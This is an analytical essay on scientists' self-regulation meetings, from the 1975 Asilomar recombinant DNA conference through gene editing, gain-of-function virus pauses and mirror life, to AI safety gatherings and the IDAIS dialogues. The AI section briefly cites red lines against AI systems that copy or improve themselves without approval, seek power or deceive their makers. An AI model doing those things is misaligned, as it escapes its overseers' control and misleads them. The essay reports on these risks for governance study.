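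The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978. A revised version took effect in January 1979 and eased the requirements, particularly for *E. coli*, because no experiment had caused any harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

A clean record is reassuring only about fairly common dangers. Suppose researchers had done 3,000 experiments. If one in 1,000 produced a dangerous organism, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. If the rate were one in 100,000, the chance would be 97%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence that the danger was absent. Experiments done under strict containment also can't show that containment was unnecessary.

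Evidence about the bacterium itself was therefore important. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that K-12 posed no serious risk of becoming an epidemic strain. Fredrickson says that one of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations, but that the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them. If he is right, a slower meeting might have produced looser rules two years earlier.

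### What Asilomar changed

The NIH would probably have issued guidelines without the Asilomar meeting. Berg's committee had asked for them in July 1974, and the NIH had created its advisory committee before the scientists arrived at Asilomar. In an email that Wain-Hobson quotes in *Spineless. Again*, the historian Susan Wright goes further, saying the conference was "designed to support a previous decision" that the NIH would develop voluntary controls.

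Britain's experience also suggests that governments would have written guidelines without Asilomar. A British working party reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before the meeting, and Britain later wrote its own guidelines, which were broadly similar to the American ones. But the working party had been considering how British science should respond to the 1974 letter, so the British case is not evidence that governments would have acted if the scientists had kept quiet.

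The two smaller meetings of 1973 and 1974 are more likely than Asilomar to have changed what happened. A half-hour discussion at the Gordon Conference led to the Academy's involvement, and a one-day meeting at MIT led to the moratorium and the request to the NIH. Without these meetings, someone else might have raised the alarm, since Boyer and Cohen's method was spreading quickly and several scientists were already worried, but probably later, after many more laboratories had started work.

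Asilomar's own contribution was to the content and timing of the rules. It gave the NIH recommendations to adopt immediately, made biological containment a central part of the rules, and encouraged scientists in different countries to follow similar principles. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) emphasises that the European Molecular Biology Organization, and not only the Americans, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

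Whether the meeting slowed the technology depends on the comparison. It ended a moratorium, so the work went faster than if the pause had continued. If nobody had raised the alarm, scientists would have avoided a delay of about seven months on the deferred experiments, followed by nearly four years of strict rules. The rules burdened some researchers more than others. Under the 1976 guidelines, a biologist studying plant genes needed only P2 and EK1 containment, while one studying tumour viruses might have to wait for space in a P4 laboratory. The rules evidently did not cripple the field, which went on to produce a large industry and most of the world's insulin.

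The rules probably didn't prevent a disaster either, because the feared accidents didn't happen even after the NIH relaxed them. Fredrickson argues that it is unfair to use this hindsight against the people at Asilomar. That is right when judging whether they acted sensibly on what they knew. But we need hindsight to measure what the meeting changed, and it suggests that the main effects were some delay and safer laboratory habits. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that the protocols are still in force in the United States and have influenced rules worldwide.

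### What the organisers left out

Critics of Asilomar mostly object to its narrow scope. Baltimore told participants at the start that they would not discuss medical uses, commerce or biological weapons. That left the safety of laboratory experiments, on which molecular biologists could claim to be the experts. Wright considers this choice political because it excluded the most fundamental questions about the technology. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), an early history of the controversy, also criticised scientists for treating a social question as a technical one.

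Some biologists made the same complaint at the time. Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, sent the meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work alone. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The organisers handed out copies of the letter, but the meeting did not formally discuss it. The NIH held a public hearing on its draft guidelines in February 1976, but by then the basic approach was settled.

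Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, not any particular rule. Hurlbut thinks this model may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but has eventually produced "reactive distrust". This is plausible, though public distrust of biotechnology has many other possible causes, including the behaviour of companies that had nothing to do with Asilomar.

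In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), written after a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site, the zoologist Matthew Cobb reports that some participants knew, but did not mention, that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were seeking a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg had learned of this a few weeks before the 1975 conference and was horrified. If the journalists had found out, they could have presented the conference as an attempt by scientists to get rich without interference.

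The patent does not show that the organisers acted out of greed. Berg had given up his own experiment more than three years earlier, and Cohen, who stood to benefit, voted against the final statement. But the people deciding how soon to resume research had a right to know that some of those in the room might profit from it.

The silence about weapons had a different cause. Baltimore later said that he and his colleagues had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone was keeping to a treaty against using the technology to make weapons (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). But the Biological Weapons Convention did not take effect until a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme.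 At the end of the conference, a Soviet spokesman told the audience that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

An open discussion of weapons would hardly have stopped that programme, since the Soviet delegates couldn't have admitted to it. It might have made other biologists more suspicious or led them to ask for inspections, but it might also have made agreement impossible in three and a half days. In defence of the narrow agenda, the 1975 meeting achieved its one limited aim, while the much broader anniversary meeting reached no single conclusion.

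Critics and defenders largely agree that self-regulation helped scientists avoid a law. *Pathogen Security*, an article on laboratory rules, counts this as a success because the NIH can update guidelines as knowledge improves. Wright's book *Molecular Politics* (1994) has a chapter called "Derailing Legislation, 1977-1978". Cobb thinks most participants accepted the Asilomar rules because they feared the federal government would impose harsher ones.

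But the scientists had also created much of the pressure for a law by announcing that their work might be dangerous. Without their 1974 letter, Congress might not have considered a law so soon. Members introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held angry hearings on research at its universities. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, quotes a scientist who told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". None of the bills passed, which the National Library of Medicine attributes to divisions within Congress.

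The defenders' argument about flexibility is stronger. The NIH relaxed its rules within three years, and a law based on the fears of 1976 would probably have been harder to change. But the rules were tied to federal grants, so they did not directly bind companies that took no federal money, and this weakness would have mattered more if the danger had been real.

The rules could also stay flexible with the public involved. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, had the NIH add lay members to its advisory committee, which a former congressman later chaired. Fredrickson feared the lay members wouldn't understand the science, but he came to support the change when he saw that it calmed the political dispute.

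## Later attempts to set limits in biology: gene editing, dangerous viruses and mirror life

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 belonged to a small field that depended largely on one funder. Scientists have since tried to limit the editing of human embryos, experiments on viruses that might cause a pandemic, and efforts to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules. A researcher in China ignored the advice on embryos, but most of the people who had hoped to build mirror bacteria dropped the idea after talking to colleagues in other fields.

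### Gene-edited babies

CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen point, made editing the genes of human embryos practical from about 2013. A child born from an edited embryo could pass the change on to later generations. In January 2015 the biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who helped invent the technique, gathered about eighteen people in Napa, California, including Berg and Baltimore from the 1975 meeting. In March the group published advice strongly discouraging anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy while the public discussed the question.

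That December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. UNESCO's bioethics committee had taken a firmer position in October, accepting changes to the human genome only for medical reasons and only if descendants did not inherit them, according to UN News (2015).

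He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began assembling a project team in June 2016, according to provincial government investigators. In November 2018, as scientists gathered in Hong Kong for a second summit, he announced that a woman had given birth to twins from embryos he had edited. He had tried to protect them against HIV by disabling a gene that the virus uses.

He Jiankui presented his project as consistent with expert advice, citing a February 2017 report in which a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be permissible under strict conditions. His trial broke several of those conditions. The committee wanted trials only where parents had no reasonable alternative, but fertility clinics could already stop a father's HIV from reaching a child by washing his sperm. The committee also wanted researchers to copy versions of genes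 that are common in healthy people, whereas the twins carried new mutations. The investigators also found that he had used forged ethics papers.

He Jiankui can't have got the idea from the report, because he had started eight months before it appeared. At most, it gave him a respectable source to cite. An outright ban would have denied him that, but he was already ignoring Chinese guidelines from 2003 that forbade what he did.

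Several American scientists knew about his plans. Some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly. The organisers of the earlier meetings had told scientists what not to do, but had not given them anyone to alert if a colleague did it anyway.

Governments then relied on the law. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and since 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant an edited human embryo. In the United States, the NIH refused in April 2015 to fund embryo editing, and since December 2015 Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering trials of it. A House committee had proposed that ban in June, so the December summit did not cause it, though the public debate after the Napa meeting may have helped. Metzl recounts in *Our WHO Expert Committee Report on Human Genome Editing* that a later World Health Organization committee still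 found the national and global rules inadequate.

The meetings probably strengthened a taboo that most scientists already accepted. By the third summit, in London in March 2023, nobody had reported a pregnancy with an edited embryo outside He Jiankui's project. But the taboo had not stopped He, who was determined and had his own money, and others may soon have more money than he did. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study heritable editing.

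### Dangerous viruses

Almost no biologists defended He Jiankui, but virologists have disagreed for years about whether to make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

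In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in such experiments. They extended it to a year and then resumed the work. The two teams had finished the disputed experiments before the pause began, and journals published both papers during it. The pause gave governments time to write rules and may have prevented stricter ones.

On 14 July 2014 eighteen critics met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, they asked scientists to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic viruses until someone had quantified the risks and benefits. Several hundred people signed their statement, and a rival group, Scientists for Science, defended the research. On 17 October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals.

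A run of accidents preceded both the working group's request and the pause that followed three months later, so the timing alone does not show that the request influenced the policy. In June the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. In early July officials announced that forgotten smallpox vials had been found on the NIH campus. On 11 July the CDC admitted that it had sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The working group opened its statement with these incidents, and the White House cited recent accidents when it announced the pause. The accidents therefore helped bring about both the meeting and the pause, much as a thaw between rival governments can produce both conferences and treaties.

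The government's choice of what to pause is better evidence that the scientists mattered. None of the accidents involved a virus that researchers had deliberately made more dangerous. The accidents gave officials reason to tighten the rules on storing and shipping microbes, which they did, but much less reason to pause one class of experiments and commission a study of its risks and benefits, as the working group had asked. But critics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had been making the same case in journals since before the accidents, so the July meeting deserves only part of the credit. The government probably acted in 2014 because of the accidents and chose these experiments because of the critics' longer campaign.

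The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began to review such projects case by case. Reviewers later approved work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. "Gain-of-function" experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous experiments of this kind in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend funding for them at home until a new policy was ready. Officials missed the order's 120-day deadline for writing that policy. Trump's administration blames Covid-19 on a laboratory leak, and that belief explains the order better than any scientists' meeting does.

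### The hazard of mirror life

The experiments on bird flu had already succeeded when the argument about them began. Nobody has yet made a mirror organism.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, a property called chirality, or handedness. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Existing life could not evolve into such an organism, because evolution proceeds in small steps and cannot flip every molecule at once, so it would have to be made in a laboratory.

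Immune systems, and the viruses that infect bacteria, recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (*Science*, December 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argue that mirror bacteria could evade many of these defences and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Mirror bacteria would find less to eat, since much natural food has the wrong handedness, but some common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness.

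A hypothetical example shows why having fewer natural enemies could matter more to mirror bacteria than having less food. Suppose an ordinary bacterial population doubles every day, but predators and viruses kill half of it, so its size stays the same. A mirror strain that grows by only 50% a day but loses only 10% of its number would multiply about 8,000-fold in a month if nothing else held it back.

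Adamala and colleagues do not think that containment would solve the problem. Laboratories have accidents, and once one group had built a deliberately weakened mirror bacterium, another could make a version without the safeguards. They also doubt that anyone could distribute medicines or other countermeasures across whole ecosystems.

### How the builders changed their minds

An informal expert meeting had earlier helped promote this research. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Virginia thinking up bold projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. One participant, John Glass, recalls in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) that everybody thought the idea was cool and that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was in the room.

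The NSF later awarded about $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), though Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million. Chinese and European funders also supported research on mirror biology.

Chemists had pointed out the danger in 1992, but few people took it seriously while the technology seemed remote. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks, including mirror life. Esvelt described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, at a restaurant in February 2022, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none could reassure him.

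From late 2023 a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. One of them was Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, was not worried at first because the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realised that the immune system might fail at an earlier step and never detect mirror cells.

Ornes's account is unusually good evidence of persuasion because several of the people who changed their minds had a professional interest in reaching the opposite conclusion. Glass, for example, came to fear that much of his last twenty years' work could be preparing the way for a catastrophe. The persuasion happened mainly in small conversations between specialists who had not known about each other's work. The most important people had already changed their minds before 38 scientists published their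 warning, along with a 299-page technical report.

According to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, Adamala later said that virtually everyone in the small community interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported that no group was known to be trying. A secret project would not show up in such a report, though it would be very ambitious. The National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation by the scientists who had issued the warning, estimated that mirror bacteria were 15 to 30 years away at the current pace, and more than ten years away even with an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. The NSF grant was less than 1% of the lower figure, so the researchers gave up exploratory work that was far from finished.

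### The return to Asilomar

Two months after the warning, about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. The agenda covered pathogens and biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, and the release of engineered organisms. The participants issued no joint statement. ISAAA AfriCenter, whose director took part, says nobody had expected guaranteed outcomes.

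Participants instead put forward separate appeals, which they called entreaties. One was against creating mirror life unless later research showed convincingly that the risks were not severe. Another was for "red lines" around experiments whose risks far outweigh their benefits. The appeal on human gene editing was only for an international debate, according to Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*. Bossu, who writes for a French group critical of genetic engineering, complains that nobody suggested a moratorium like the one of the 1970s. Bossu overlooks the appeal on mirror life, which amounts to a moratorium, but describes the rest fairly.

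A reporter for *Science* wrote that no one at the meeting argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. So the participants agreed most clearly about an organism that hardly anyone still wanted to make. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale doubted that a meeting could repeat what the first Asilomar conference did. He told Michigan Public (2025) that only a tiny number of people did such work in 1975, but the tools are now cheap and widespread.

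### What funders and governments adopted

In June 2025 nearly a hundred experts attended workshops on mirror life hosted by the Institut Pasteur in Paris. According to the institute, they agreed that nobody should create mirror organisms and that funders could help by refusing to fund the work. Several funders have refused, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, which explained its decision that November. Britain's public research funder took a more limited step, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

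Governments and international bodies have mostly made recommendations. UNESCO's bioethics committee proposed a precautionary global moratorium. *Mirror Life*, a March 2026 brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, suggests a global forum to define red lines. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that the British government has promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks, and that NTI and a Chinese arms control association jointly called for national and international safeguards. None of these steps is a legal ban. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life, which he considered "a simple ask".

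These endorsements are less independent than they look. Some of the warning's authors helped found a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, with money from Coefficient Giving and others. The fund co-organised the Paris conference and provides the secretariat for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting advice for governments. If the same people arrange many of the meetings, agreement across them is weaker evidence than agreement across meetings organised independently.

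The fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop in September 2025, but a separate committee planned it, and the participants were more divided. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one speaker said that significant evidence about the threat was missing, and another said it was too early to identify ways to reduce the risk. The workshop is better evidence than the Paris agreement of what a wider group of specialists thinks, although it also gave a lot of time to people who develop mirror molecules as drugs.

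### What remains in dispute

Some scientists doubt the hazard itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short mirror peptides provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and should still work. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage".

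But other evidence suggests that mirror bacteria could be dangerous. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, and computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against them. Researchers can test much of this without making anything close to a mirror bacterium, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Fady's organisation is offering grants for such experiments.

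People who agree that mirror organisms would be dangerous disagree about where research should stop. Mirror molecules are useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and nobody in the debate considers them especially dangerous. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a working mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in a cell. Adamala thinks it is the natural place to stop, because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might make medicines more efficiently, and he sees a large gap between them and a living cell. The scientists easily agreed to give up mirror organisms, which had little practical use, but have not agreed to give up the potentially much more useful ribosome.

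### Four conditions for restraint

| | Edited babies | Dangerous viruses | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laboratories | Many, with a fertility clinic's help | Probably dozens | None yet |
| Commercial value | Potentially large | Small | Small for organisms, larger for molecules |
| Control by funders | Weak, since private money is enough | Strong for publicly funded work | Strong, since the cost is so high |
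| Timing of the first meeting or pause | Nearly four years before the first births | After the disputed experiments | At least a decade before it is feasible |
| Result so far | One known violation | Temporary pauses, then changing rules | Known projects abandoned |

The number of laboratories matters because any one of them can break an agreement for everybody. Suppose each capable laboratory has a 1% chance of breaking it within ten years, independently of the others. The chance that they all comply is then 90% with ten laboratories but only 5% with 300. Even an organiser who did well enough to persuade 99% of the field would not have stopped He Jiankui.

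Funders can make up for some of this if the work is expensive. The American pause of 2014 affected virologists who disagreed with it, because they needed government grants. He Jiankui raised his own money, so no grant agency could stop him by refusing to fund him. A mirror bacterium would probably cost far more than one scientist could raise quietly, so the foundations' refusals are more useful than they would have been in his case.

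An early meeting helps mainly because people have less to lose. Fouchier and Kawaoka already had results to publish by the time anyone asked them to pause, while Adamala and Glass had no results yet, only hopes for their research. But meeting early was not enough for the Napa group, which met nearly four years before He Jiankui's announcement. Three cases are too few to show which of the four conditions matters most, especially as mirror life is the most favourable case on all of them.

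Those conditions can also change. The UN advisers warn that continued progress on mirror components could make a mirror organism cheaper and easier to build, so more people might try. If mirror ribosomes become a profitable way to make drugs, companies will have a reason to pay for much of that progress themselves, and a foundation's refusal to fund it will matter less.

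## Meetings of AI researchers and companies

Biologists gave up mirror bacteria when the work was at least a decade from success and nobody was making money from it. AI researchers began holding large meetings about the dangers of their field in 2015, when technology companies were already competing to hire them. The first of these meetings led to new money for safety research. Two other gatherings, attended by people who worried about AI, helped start companies that then raced to build it. Meetings that made a company or a government hold back are much harder to find.

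### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity then run by volunteers, gathered about 80 AI researchers, company leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics in San Juan. To encourage candour, the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a talk without the speaker's permission, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

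By the end of the meeting, essentially everyone there had signed an open letter supporting research to make AI more robust and beneficial, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 A Year in Review*. This is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because researchers rarely oppose more research and some signatories could expect to apply for the funding.

On 15 January Elon Musk, who had attended, donated $10 million to the institute. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes him giving the letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

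The meeting can't have done much to change Musk's view of the danger, though. He had publicly compared developing AI to summoning a demon the previous October, and CSER (2015), a Cambridge University centre that studies risks to human survival, described him as one of its advisers when it announced the gift. But before the gift he had mostly put money into AI companies, partly, he said, to keep an eye on them. The conference may have persuaded him that there were respectable scientists to fund instead.

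The institute invited research proposals that month, and nearly 300 teams applied. In July it announced about $7 million for 37 projects. One, at Berkeley, would study how AI systems could learn what people want by watching them, and another dealt with human control of weapons. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, considered this the first set of grants aimed at drawing mainstream academics into the field.

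Open Philanthropy also thought that some of the projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. If a third would have, the programme added about 25 projects. This is the best available estimate of the conference's effect, but it comes from a co-funder, and the institute's staff reviewed it before publication. Open Philanthropy wrote it before any of the research was done, and warned that the work might prove useless.

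According to the same review, the organisers told finalists that proposals for under $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winning projects included so little on deep learning, the technique behind most of the later progress in AI.

Interest in AI safety was already growing before the San Juan conference. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller in 2014, and Open Philanthropy named AI as a priority in March 2015 as part of a wider review of global risks. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later called the conference a turning point, but one of his colleagues had received one of the grants. The conference probably brought academic research on AI safety forward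 by a year or two and made it more respectable.

### The principle against racing

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, where biologists had met in 1975. More than a hundred attendees voted on draft principles for AI, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% supported. The 90% threshold favoured uncontroversial wording, since just over a tenth of voters could block any principle that would have constrained them.

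One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles is that teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". The signatories of the principles included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, the research director of OpenAI; and Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed all the principles in a resolution that created no legal duties.

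The signatories' companies went on to race each other. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google, DeepMind's owner, planned to accept more risk to release AI products faster. In March 2023, two weeks after incorporating a new AI company, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a launch date.

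OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The principle doesn't help settle whether the company cut corners, because it doesn't define the term, set a minimum testing time, or appoint anyone to judge complaints.

A clearer principle would still have had little effect without a penalty. Suppose two companies are about to release rival models. If both spend three months on safety tests, each earns $100 million. If only one skips the tests, it earns $140 million and the other earns $50 million. If both skip them, each earns $80 million. Each company earns more by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, even if both chief executives have signed a principle against it. A fine of more than $40 million for skipping would make testing more profitable in either case.

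Of all companies' own rules, OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closest to the principle. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This went further than anything in the Asilomar text, so the idea probably came from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI kept the power to decide when the promise applied.

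### Gatherings that sped AI up

Hassabis and Shane Legg had already decided to start DeepMind when they spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. The summit was run by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, whose researchers were already warning that superhuman AI could be catastrophic. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was one of the institute's main donors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, introduced the two men to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, has described preparing a remark about chess to catch Thiel's attention. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014.

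The summit gave DeepMind's founders access to an investor, Peter Thiel. They already had the idea for the company and went partly to meet him, so they would presumably have tried to reach him some other way. But in 2010 few investors wanted to fund AI research with no product in sight. That changed after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and large companies began bidding for people who could build such networks. Without the summit, DeepMind might have started about two years later, or stayed smaller.

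The dinner behind OpenAI is a weaker example of a meeting that changed a technology's course. In the summer of 2015 Musk, Sam Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, a software executive, met with several others at a hotel near Stanford University to discuss whether a new laboratory could still compete with Google. They announced OpenAI that December, with pledges of $1 billion. Altman had already proposed such a laboratory to Musk in an email in May, which later came out in a lawsuit. The dinner helped recruit Brockman and Sutskever, but Altman and Musk already had the plan, the money and the motive, and could easily have arranged another dinner.

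These stories have the same weaknesses as the stories about treaties. They come mainly from founders, and nobody writes about the dinners that led to no company. They are somewhat easier to believe, because an investment or a new job leaves a record and needs only a few people to agree. A founder who wants to build AI faster has to persuade one investor, but slowing it down requires persuading every leading company or a government that can compel them. A meeting that persuades people equally well of either course is therefore more likely to speed AI up.

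Both gatherings included people who feared what AI might do. Musk and Altman wanted a laboratory outside Google's control, partly because they thought it would be safer, so they created a rival to DeepMind. Organisers of safety meetings can't assume that fear will lead participants to build less.

### Chinese and Western scientists

The most sustained series of meetings on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, started it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and, according to IDAIS, takes no money from AI companies. The scientists issue a joint statement at each meeting.

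| Meeting | Main subject | What the scientists asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | An international process to coordinate on advanced AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | "Red lines" for AI | No AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 2024 | Oversight and emergencies | An international body, and proof of safety from developers |
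| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives people | Compulsory safety tests, and red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Testing and delayed release, under a "legal compact" |

The participants have had good access to Chinese decision-makers. They met senior Chinese officials and company executives after both the Beijing and Shanghai discussions, and IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. The organisers describe no similar meeting with American officials. In Venice, the scientists presented their proposals to policymakers and to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

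Company participation has been just as uneven. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, signed the red lines. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. But IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which covers the first four meetings, lists no signatory identified as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

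Zhipu is the most promising lead on whether the meetings affect company conduct. In May 2024, two months after its chief executive signed the red lines from the Beijing meeting, it was the only Chinese company among the first sixteen to sign voluntary safety commitments at a government summit in Seoul. The companies promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable. The Beijing meeting may have helped, but an executive willing to sign the red lines was likely to sign the Seoul commitments anyway.

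At the London meeting, the scientists turned to dangers from criminals and terrorists, which threaten both governments. They predicted that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full statement, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they also asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger tests and delays. They wanted this in law because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. A law could change the companies' incentives in a way the 2017 principle could not, but none of the signatories could enact one.

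### Whose wording came first?

If the dialogues influenced governments, some of their language might appear later in official documents. Chinese officials do now use similar language. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged countries to "forestall loss of control" and "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) repeats the second phrase almost word for word.

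The trouble is that most of this language appeared in China before the dialogues adopted it:

| Idea | In the dialogues | In a Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| AI must stay under human control | Shanghai, July 2025 | Ethical norms published by the science ministry, 2021 |
| People could lose control of AI | Near Oxford, October 2023 | Speech by China's UN ambassador, July 2023 |
| AI safety is a global public good | Venice, September 2024 | Paper by several Chinese institutions, July 2024 |
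| AI might copy itself and seek power | Beijing, March 2024 | Framework from a cybersecurity standards committee, September 2024 |

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar, chaired the body that drew up the 2021 norms and led the drafting of the 2024 paper. He also signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. He is at least as likely to have brought these ideas to the dialogues as to have picked them up there.

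Only the last idea in the table appeared in the dialogues first. The standards committee warned that AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and seek power, dangers close to those in two of the Beijing red lines. But OpenAI had discussed both dangers when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the committee could have learned of them without the dialogue. The committee also listed them only as risks, whereas the scientists wanted governments to prohibit such systems.

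The Venice statement includes "early-warning thresholds" and plans for emergencies, and Xi's 2026 speech called for early warning and emergency response systems. But in July 2024, two months before Venice, the Communist Party's leadership had already listed AI safety alongside public-safety problems such as pandemics. Xi could also have picked up these ideas from his own advisers, foreign governments or the government-linked talks between China and the United States.

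Western texts provide no clearer case of influence. The governments at the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, warned of "catastrophic" harm from AI. The scientists released their first statement only the day before the summit opened, probably too late to affect the governments' text. In Venice, the scientists said they were building on safety policies that companies had already adopted, so in that case the companies influenced the meeting.

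### China's AI safety institute

A new institution would be better evidence of the dialogues' influence than a shared phrase. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Yao, Xue, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the scientist Zeng Yi helped build it, and all four had signed statements at the dialogues.

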